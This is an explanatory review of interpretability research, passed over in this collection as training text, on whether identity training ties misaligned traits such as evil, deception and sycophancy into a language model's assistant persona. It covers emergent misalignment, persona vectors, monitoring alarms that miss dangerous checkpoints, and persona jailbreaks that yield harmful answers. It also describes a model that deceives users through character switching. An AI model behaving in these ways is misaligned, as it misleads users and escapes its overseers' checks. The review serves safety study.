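# Measuring with persona vectors and representation geometry whether identity training integrates misaligned traits

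## The question and what an answer would look like inside a model

Companies that build large language models train them to answer as a particular character. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT each have a name, a manner, a set of values and a fairly fixed account of what they are. Identity training is any training that gives a model such a character or account of itself. The main kind is character training, in which developers choose a personality and train the model to show it across many conversations.

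Models can also pick up traits that nobody chose. Bad training data can make a model deceptive or hostile to people, even in situations the data didn't cover. Identity training might then make the unwanted trait part of the assistant's default character, or leave it in the network but separate from that character. A misaligned trait is integrated if it is active in the model's default identity and causally tied to it, and separate if it is present but independent of that identity or limited to some contexts.

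This can be hard to see from a model's behavior. A model whose bad trait appears only in rare contexts can give the same answers on a standard safety test as a model without the trait, and a model that misbehaves everywhere may do so as its usual self or in the voice of some other character. Researchers have therefore looked for the difference in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. No published study appears to have run the full test, which would involve giving identity training to a model with known misaligned traits, then intervening on its internals to see whether trait and identity had become coupled. Existing experiments each cover part of that test.

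### Directions in a model's activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model could count as a mind, illustrates the process with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One part of a layer carries information about "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan". Another part combines the two names and retrieves the fact that he plays basketball. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer.

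A list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, and much interpretability research rests on the finding that many concepts and traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions. A persona vector, for instance, is the direction researchers get by subtracting a model's average activations without a trait from its average activations with it. To measure how strongly a trait is present, researchers project the activation h onto the trait's direction v. If v has length one, the projection is h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ and so on through the list.

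Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the lengths of both vectors, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Intuition from two or three dimensions is misleading here. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 can be far above chance. But real activations cluster in parts of the space, so a fair baseline has to come from unrelated directions in the same model.

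A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but researchers have to intervene to test whether the model uses it. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction in the activations while the model writes. Ablation sets the projection on a direction to zero by replacing the activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the unit vector in that direction. If a behaviour disappears under ablation, it depended on something along that direction.

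Both interventions are imprecise. Strong steering makes a model's answers incoherent, so in OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) increased the strength only as long as no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. In the experiments that Beckmann and Butlin review, steering a persona works in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones.

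Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights, but it can have the same effect as changing its activations directly. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, learns a small low-rank change to the weights. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple LoRA can learn to add the same vector b to every activation. If b is a multiple of a persona direction, the fine-tuning is equivalent to permanently steering the model along that direction.

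### Emergent misalignment and its test models

Most experiments on misaligned traits start from a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks in which the assistant's answer always contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't warn about. The resulting model also misbehaved on topics unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that included praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment.

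The original experiment included two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second dataset contains the same flawed code, the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's answer makes sense without assuming bad intentions.

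In at least one model, the educational framing in that control limited the misalignment to prompts worded like the training data rather than preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues later wrapped the test questions in wording that resembled the educational training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording, and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

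Later work mostly uses other data. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues published three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and models fine-tuned on these have become the standard test models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model, based on eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training subject. Wang and colleagues got similar results in GPT-4o with wrong advice on law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

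The effect is real but inconsistent. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of a tool for explaining activations, mixed the three advice datasets half and half with ordinary chat data and reports that only one of six small models became clearly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in the open model Qwen3-32B. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples could at first erase the effect almost immediately, and some of the reported misalignment may come from surface features of the data and from the way researchers score answers. A geometric study therefore needs to show that its model has a misaligned trait before it can draw conclusions from finding no sign of one.

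Most studies score misalignment with one number, the share of answers that another language model judges to be misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, across eight open models and thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. The paper's definition of misalignment is also stricter than the usual one. Both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the training subject, and the model's behaviour must really have changed. Loss of ability doesn't count, because a careless judge can mistake worse answers for malicious ones.

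Datasets that produce different misbehaviour might still work through the same misaligned-persona direction, meaning a direction, or a small set of them, whose strength correlates with emergent misalignment. Earlier work on the advice models found nearly the same direction in each. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison on the open model Olmo-3.1-32B and included insecure code. The directions from the medical and financial models had an average cosine similarity of +0.77. For the medical and insecure-code models it was −0.04, which means their directions had essentially no overlap.

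They then tried ablation on the medical model, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before ablation. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction they had extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is one pair of models with a low starting rate, and a single ablation can go wrong for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction labeled "misalignment" in one model will have the same effect in another.

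### The persona selection model and what "central" could mean

Asking whether a trait belongs to a model's identity assumes that the model has something like an identity. The most developed account of what that might be is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which describes the language model as something like an author and the assistant as one of its characters. During pretraining, when the model learns to predict text of every kind, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots from science fiction. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a product, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

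The forum version of *the persona selection model* states the theory formally in Bayesian terms. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example, a request x with a response y, then acts as evidence that increases the weight of characters that would have answered x with y and decreases the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the current conversation narrows further. The theory does not require that the Assistant be one coherent character in every context, or that it account for all of the system's behavior.

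Emergent misalignment fits this account. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code shifts the model toward characters with those traits, and the traits also appear in other tasks. The educational control fits too, because writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of malice.

*The persona selection model* may explain too easily why training on insecure code makes a model misaligned. One reader argued in the comments that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed good after training on it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the training examples are much worse than ordinary carelessness. In each one, the assistant fills a short gap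 in a template with code that contains a security hole. By one estimate in the thread, about a sixth of the examples open a file's permissions to everyone for no reason. The reply is fair, but it doesn't meet the reader's request for surprising predictions made in advance.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. In their models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmful answers became rarer the further a question lay from the training data in the original model's activation space, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 across four models. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. However, the four values for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the instructed persona (−0.66) followed the same pattern as the fine-tuned model (−0.65). The result counts against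 a single evil character that takes over everywhere, but it counts less against a distribution over characters that shifts with context, which Marks and colleagues propose.

A deeper disagreement is about whether anything in the system other than the character pursues goals. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the simulated Assistant, which Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view. At the other extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The router view is in between. It holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to present, and that this choice can serve a goal none of the characters has. In other variants, another character plays the Assistant, as an actor would, or the network simulates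 a whole story whose plot leads the Assistant to turn bad.

The evidence does not settle the question. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, where heads would lead to a task the model tends to choose and tails to one it tends to avoid. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained model behind it stayed near even odds across many versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences can shape text that is not in the Assistant's voice, which is evidence against the idea that the model is still a pure predictor after post-training. The result does not show where in the model the preferences are, and Marks and colleagues note that both extreme views can explain it.

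On the operating-system view, the Assistant is the only place where a trait could be central, so a tight link between a misaligned trait and the Assistant's direction would be enough to show that the trait is integrated. On the router view, looking for that link might miss an integrated trait. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the system deceives its users although no character lies. A dishonesty direction taken from lying characters might then show nothing unusual, even though deception would be a stable part of how the system works.

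Even without a router, it is unclear what counts as the model's self. Beckmann and Butlin leave three candidates: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of that conversation during which one persona is active, and the mechanisms behind a persona wherever it appears. A self-representation, the part of the activations that represents the model's own identity, might track any of these, or there might be no single self-representation. In practice, researchers use proxies, mainly the Assistant Axis, which is the direction in activation space that separates a chat model's default assistant character from the other characters it can play.

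### Four signs of integration

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a trait is part of a model's identity. The four signs below are working criteria, put together for this report from the kinds of measurements researchers already make. No experiment has validated them as a set.

The overlap between directions takes the least work to check. If a misaligned trait has become part of the assistant character, the cosine between its direction and the assistant's may be well above the cosine for unrelated traits, and identity training should have raised it. If the trait is separate, its cosine would be similar to that of unrelated traits. A strongly negative cosine would mean that the trait opposes the assistant character, so more of the trait means less of the assistant.

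The test for joint activation across contexts is whether the two projections rise and fall together over many different conversations. An integrated trait would be detectable whenever the default assistant is speaking, whether the topic is recipes, taxes or code. A separate trait would be absent most of the time, or would appear only when the assistant projection drops. The contexts have to be varied because a trait that depends on a trigger won't appear until the trigger is present.

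Causal influence is the hardest to establish and should count the most. To test it, researchers steer or ablate one direction and measure how the other direction and the model's behaviour change. If the trait is integrated, strengthening the assistant direction should also bring out the misaligned behaviour, and removing the trait should disrupt the assistant persona. If the trait is separate, changing the assistant direction should leave it unaffected, or strengthening that direction should suppress it.

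The last sign is endorsement, meaning that after misbehaving the model describes the behaviour as its own and in keeping with its values, rather than attributing it to someone else. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers and insecure code. In its written reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained ones sometimes named another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Judged by endorsement, that looks like a separate trait. But identity training changes self-description more directly than anything else. A model can learn to write "I value honesty" without any change in the mechanism that produces its lies, so endorsement alone is weak evidence either way.

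### A worked example in three dimensions

The first two signs are easy to confuse, so consider an example of how they differ in which activations have only three entries. Let the assistant direction be a = (1, 0, 0) and the misaligned direction be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry stands for everything else the model represents. Both directions have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.6. In a real model, that would be a very large overlap.

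Now let fine-tuning shift the average activation by d = (−1, 2, 0). The projection on v changes by −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.0, and the projection on a changes by −1. The misaligned trait has grown stronger and the assistant weaker, although their directions point largely the same way. Two other shifts would have raised v by exactly as much:

| Shift after fine-tuning | Change along v (misaligned) | Change along a (assistant) |
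|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2, 0) | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| (0, 1.25, 0) | +1.0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The cosine between a and v is 0.6 in all three rows because both directions are fixed. Joint movement depends on where the activations went, so a study that reports only one of these measurements doesn't establish the other.

Overlap also complicates the causal test. Take an activation h = (2, 1, 0), which has a projection of 2.0 on both the misaligned direction v and the assistant direction a. Ablating v gives (2, 1, 0) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The misaligned reading is now zero, but the subtraction alone has also lowered the assistant reading from 2.0 to 0.8. If the model then stopped behaving like an assistant, a researcher might conclude that its identity depended on the misaligned trait, when the ablation had directly reduced both readings. One remedy is to ablate only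 the part of v that is perpendicular to a, here the direction (0, 1, 0). That gives (2, 0, 0), which keeps the assistant reading at 2.0 and lowers the misaligned reading to 1.2. If the misbehaviour stops, it depended on something outside the assistant direction. If it continues, the component the two directions share becomes the more likely cause, which strengthens the case for integration.

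## Persona vectors: following a trait through fine-tuning

Researchers need a direction for a misaligned trait before they can follow it through training, and most now find one with the same method. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025 as part of Anthropic's fellowship program. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes their tests, which focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method is easy to reuse because it starts from only a trait's name and a short description. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits.

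### How researchers extract a persona vector

*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of the work, reports that another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the prompts and questions from a description of the trait. Claude wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts. One pair was "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". Claude also wrote 40 neutral questions whose answers could reveal the trait, such as one about how people should treat animals.

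The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers drop answers that don't match their prompt. A model may ignore the instruction to be evil, and keeping its polite answers in the evil set would make the two sets look more alike than they should.

For each remaining answer, the researchers average the model's activations over all the tokens of the answer. They then average over answers and subtract:

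v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the mean activation for answers that show the trait and h̄₋ the mean for answers that don't. Anything the two sets have in common, such as the language or the topic, mostly cancels out.

The subtraction gives one vector per layer. The researchers steer the model with each vector and choose the layer whose vector changes the model's behavior most. Steering also checks that the vector affects behavior. Adding the evil vector makes the model start talking about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector makes it invent information.

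### How well the shift predicts behavior

The fine-tuning shift is the change in a model's average activation, on a fixed set of prompts, projected onto the persona vector:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / |v|

This is the "change along v" from the worked example in the previous section. Chen and colleagues computed it for models they had fine-tuned on two kinds of data. Some datasets openly displayed one of the three traits. Others contained only mistakes, such as wrong math solutions or bad medical advice, and were paired with correct versions as controls. Training on flawed math made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

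Chen and colleagues found that a trait's shift correlated closely with its expression after training, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. But the shift for one trait also correlated with the expression of other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a higher evil reading is partly evidence that the model has got worse in general. Beckmann and Butlin likewise point out that persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning and are not cleanly independent.

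Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether such readings could serve as an alarm during training. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. On datasets they had not used for calibration, an alarm based on a single evil vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. An alarm based on seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

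Some of that improvement came from the statistical model rather than the extra traits. The single-vector alarm used linear regression, and with the same kind of regression the seven-trait alarm missed 16.6% and wrongly flagged 21.1%. The choice of traits also mattered. When Nghiem and colleagues kept the better statistical model but replaced the seven traits with traits of style, such as humor and formality, the alarm missed 36.9%.

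Harmless training can also cause a large shift in a model's trait readings. In one comparison, the same models learned either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, the sensible answers caused 72% as much drift in the seven trait readings as the reckless ones, yet no model trained on sensible answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.46% of the time. A large shift is therefore weak evidence of misalignment without a benign run to compare it with.

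Alarms calibrated on models that weren't misaligned when training began failed on models that already were, and recalibration didn't make them reliable. This is a more serious limit for studying identity training, because a full test of integration would start with a misaligned model.

Persona vectors can also screen data before training. For each example, researchers project the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer to the same prompt onto the persona vector. The difference between the two projections is the example's score. Anthropic tried this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Training on the examples with the highest sycophancy scores produced the most sycophantic models, and the method caught some examples that a language-model judge had missed.

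Screening has since failed in a case where it would have been useful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more wrong the answers were, the further the model moved along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, even on 50 neutral questions. The researchers then taught the model single false facts using two kinds of dataset. One came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the other from a model given a description of a world in which the fact was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but both kinds had about the same projections on every persona vector. The vectors detected that the data was false but didn't show which version would cause more misalignment.

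### Preventative steering

Subtracting a bad trait's vector after training reduces the trait but tends to make the model less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. During training, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes h + εv, where v is the trait's vector and ε sets the strength.

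Shifting a model's activations toward evil during training can leave the model less evil afterward. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Evil training data normally pushes the model to learn this shift, because the shift makes the data easier to predict. If researchers supply the shift, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a more ordinary problem. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%. Preventative steering brought hallucination to the same level with 79% accuracy.

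A simplified calculation shows what the added vector does. Let x be the model's own level of the trait, starting at 0, and let t be the level that best fits the training data. If the training loss is ½(x − t)², training pushes x by an amount proportional to t − x, so x rises until it reaches t. Steering adds ε to the model's own level, so the push becomes proportional to t − x − ε. If ε equals t, the initial push is zero and x stays at 0. If ε is larger than t, the initial push is negative and x falls to t − ε, which is below zero.

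Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The loss on evil training data was lowest at a strength of about 0.75, but they used a strength of 2, which changed the training signal along the evil vector from positive to negative. After training, with the added vector removed, the protected model's projection on the evil vector was 7.0 below the original model's, while an unprotected model's was 5.7 above it. Evil expression reached 91.7 out of 100 without protection and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the protection depends on the vector's direction.

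Grant and colleagues also intervened on the training signal, without using a steering vector. When they forced the signal's component along the evil vector to be negative, one pass through the evil data produced an evil score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 without the intervention. Forcing the component to be positive produced a score of 97.7 even on ordinary data, although it made the model much less coherent. These results are good evidence that the evil vector plays a causal role in learning the trait.

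But removing the component had almost no effect, and the model still reached 89.6. If the vaccine explanation were right, removal should have had a larger effect, since the model no longer had any direct push along the evil vector. Training must be able to produce the trait in other ways. Tracking only one vector could therefore miss some of what the model has learned, and blocking only one may not prevent the trait.

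Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had trained to be evil and continued training it on the same kind of data. It ended 61 points less evil with steering than without. Steering in the opposite direction can backfire. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a model away from a misaligned direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%.

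### Side effects on refusal

The early tests of preventative steering checked that models kept their general abilities, mainly with MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They didn't check whether the models still refused harmful requests. In a November 2026 audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this for the sycophancy and hallucination vectors. They fine-tuned three models on data that displayed each trait, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that got a harmful answer.

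| Model | Vector | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, strength 3 | Trait expression left at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
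| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. In the Llama model, successful attacks fell by almost two thirds, while nearly all the hallucination remained. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks would have missed the change in refusal. The sycophancy vector had small effects that differed between models and between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the HarmBench result ended where it started, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

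Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. That would make sense for hallucination, since inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should have declined. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have badly weakened refusal, and the added vector may instead have limited that damage by interfering with everything the model learned from the data. Grant and colleagues saw a similar effect on a harmless habit. When they wrote their evil training data in capital letters, a model trained without preventative steering learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% for a model trained with it.

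The audit can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a run with an unrelated vector of the same length. It also used only one run per setting. Either way, the result complicates causal tests of integration. Refusing harmful requests is one of the main things developers train the assistant character to do, so an intervention on a trait vector could change the assistant's behavior merely because the vector overlaps with refusal.

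### The directions exist before the assistant does

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) show that the directions for traits form long before identity training, so finding a strong evil direction in a finished assistant may tell us little about that assistant. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions.

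A model in pretraining doesn't follow system prompts, so the researchers adapted the method. They described a character called Alex who has the trait (for evil, Alex intends to cause harm) and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do in some situation. As in the original method, a judge removed answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. The researchers then tested whether adding the vector changed the model's answers to a separate set of neutral prompts.

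Working vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil trait reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining versions, but they could still steer the finished chat model toward the same traits.

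Post-training changed how strongly the models responded to steering. OLMo-3 went through three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. After supervised fine-tuning, steering toward impoliteness had less effect, but steering toward evil and sycophancy had more. The effect for those two fell mainly during DPO and changed little during reinforcement learning.

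Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens a persona that pretraining has already formed, which fits the persona selection model. But they measure how far an added vector can push the model, and a model that is harder to push toward evil doesn't necessarily have less evil in its ordinary activations. The result is also less clear in a second model, Apertus-8B. Evil vectors extracted before that model had seen 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model, although early vectors for other traits mostly still worked.

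In tests of integration, a working evil vector is not evidence of an evil assistant, because the well-behaved OLMo-3 chat model also has one.

### Amount and identity

A persona vector measures how much of a trait is present, but the way researchers build it limits what else it can reveal. They subtract the model's average activations on answers without the trait from its average activations on answers with it, so any sense of identity active in both cancels out. An evil prompt gives the model a different character to play, while "You are a helpful AI" leaves it close to its default. The evil vector may therefore also include some movement away from the assistant, and the method doesn't separate this from movement toward evil.

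Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a trait from a persona, which they define as a stable, recognizable profile of beliefs, values and traits. Two personas can share a trait, so the projection on a dishonesty vector could be the same whether the assistant has become dishonest or the model has switched to another character.

A trait's vector may also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeats the extraction with the model playing various characters, and its abstract reports that the representation of the same trait differs materially between them. Vectors extracted from the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model plays another character, which is when a trait separate from the assistant character would be most likely to show.

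The average shift also can't distinguish an integrated trait from one tied to a narrow context. An integrated trait might shift the projection by 1.0 in each of ten conversations, while a narrow one might shift it by 10 in one conversation and not at all in the other nine, and both would average 1.0. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the projection for each conversation. To find out whether the model is still speaking as the assistant when the trait appears, they also need a direction for the assistant character, measured in the same conversations.

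## The Assistant Axis and the search for a self-representation

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Assistant Axis, which researchers use as a proxy for a model's identity. The paper extended the persona-vector method from single traits to whole characters and studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, from lawyer and editor to ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly (while still calling itself an AI) or not at all. They averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so one role could produce two vectors. They also collected 1,200 answers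 from the model as itself, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

Next they ran principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, but these components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

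The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters toward one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants toward the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The later components varied more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, and in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

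Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly, because the first component might not separate the assistant from other characters in every model:

a = h̄_default − h̄_roles

Here h̄_default is the mean activation when the model answers as itself, and h̄_roles is the mean of the vectors for full role-play. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. Since h̄_roles averages hundreds of different characters, a low projection shows that the model has moved away from the assistant but not which character it has moved toward.

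### What the axis controls, and where it comes from

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered without steering that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

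Steering toward the assistant, by contrast, significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. When steering prevented a harmful answer, the model usually gave a harmless one rather than refusing.

Part of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues used the axes from two chat models to steer the corresponding base models, which had only been pretrained. When steered toward the assistant end, the base models completed openings such as "My job is to" with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to begin as a direction for helpful humans and to become associated with AI during post-training. Its presence in a finished model doesn't show that identity training has created a self, and the same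 is true of the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found early in pretraining.

### How firmly the assistant stays in place

To see whether models remain the assistant in longer conversations, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user for up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

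The latest user message predicted much of where the next answer would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). The model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. It is unclear how much of a low reading comes from the topic of the conversation rather than the model's character. The axis was built from answers to the same questions, which mostly cancels the effect of topic, but a conversation about grief and one about a spreadsheet differ in topic and possibly also in the model's character.

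Models further from the assistant were also more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character still mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel although both were about equally far from the assistant. Answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. This pattern might not hold in a misaligned model, since harmful fine-tuning can change the assistant's own position relative to the other characters.

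Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model toward the assistant's region of this space but only "loosely tethers" it there. If so, a misaligned trait that is separate from the assistant could still matter in everyday use, because an ordinary emotional conversation can move the model out of that region.

Even in coding, models may be less stable than those conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long agentic coding sessions, tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found substantial drift in some of them. The drift mainly affected tone and answers about identity, and compressing the earlier conversation didn't reliably reset it. These results come from a judge's scores of the models' answers, so they don't show whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

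### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Activation capping sets a minimum projection on the axis, τ, and raises any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one. If τ is 3 and an activation has a projection of 1, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 3. If the projection is already 4, nothing changes. Capping at one layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

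With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues chose those settings by comparing many options on the same kinds of tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests. The benchmarks also didn't cover fiction or requested role-play, the abilities that a limit on leaving the assistant character seems most likely to harm.

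Capping helps only if the assistant character is itself safe. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the misaligned direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the assistant direction, so raising the assistant projection by 2 would raise the misaligned projection by 1.2. For an integrated trait, capping could therefore strengthen the behavior it is meant to prevent. Researchers could use this as a causal test by capping a model with known misaligned traits and checking whether the misbehavior falls or rises.

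### Different axes in different languages

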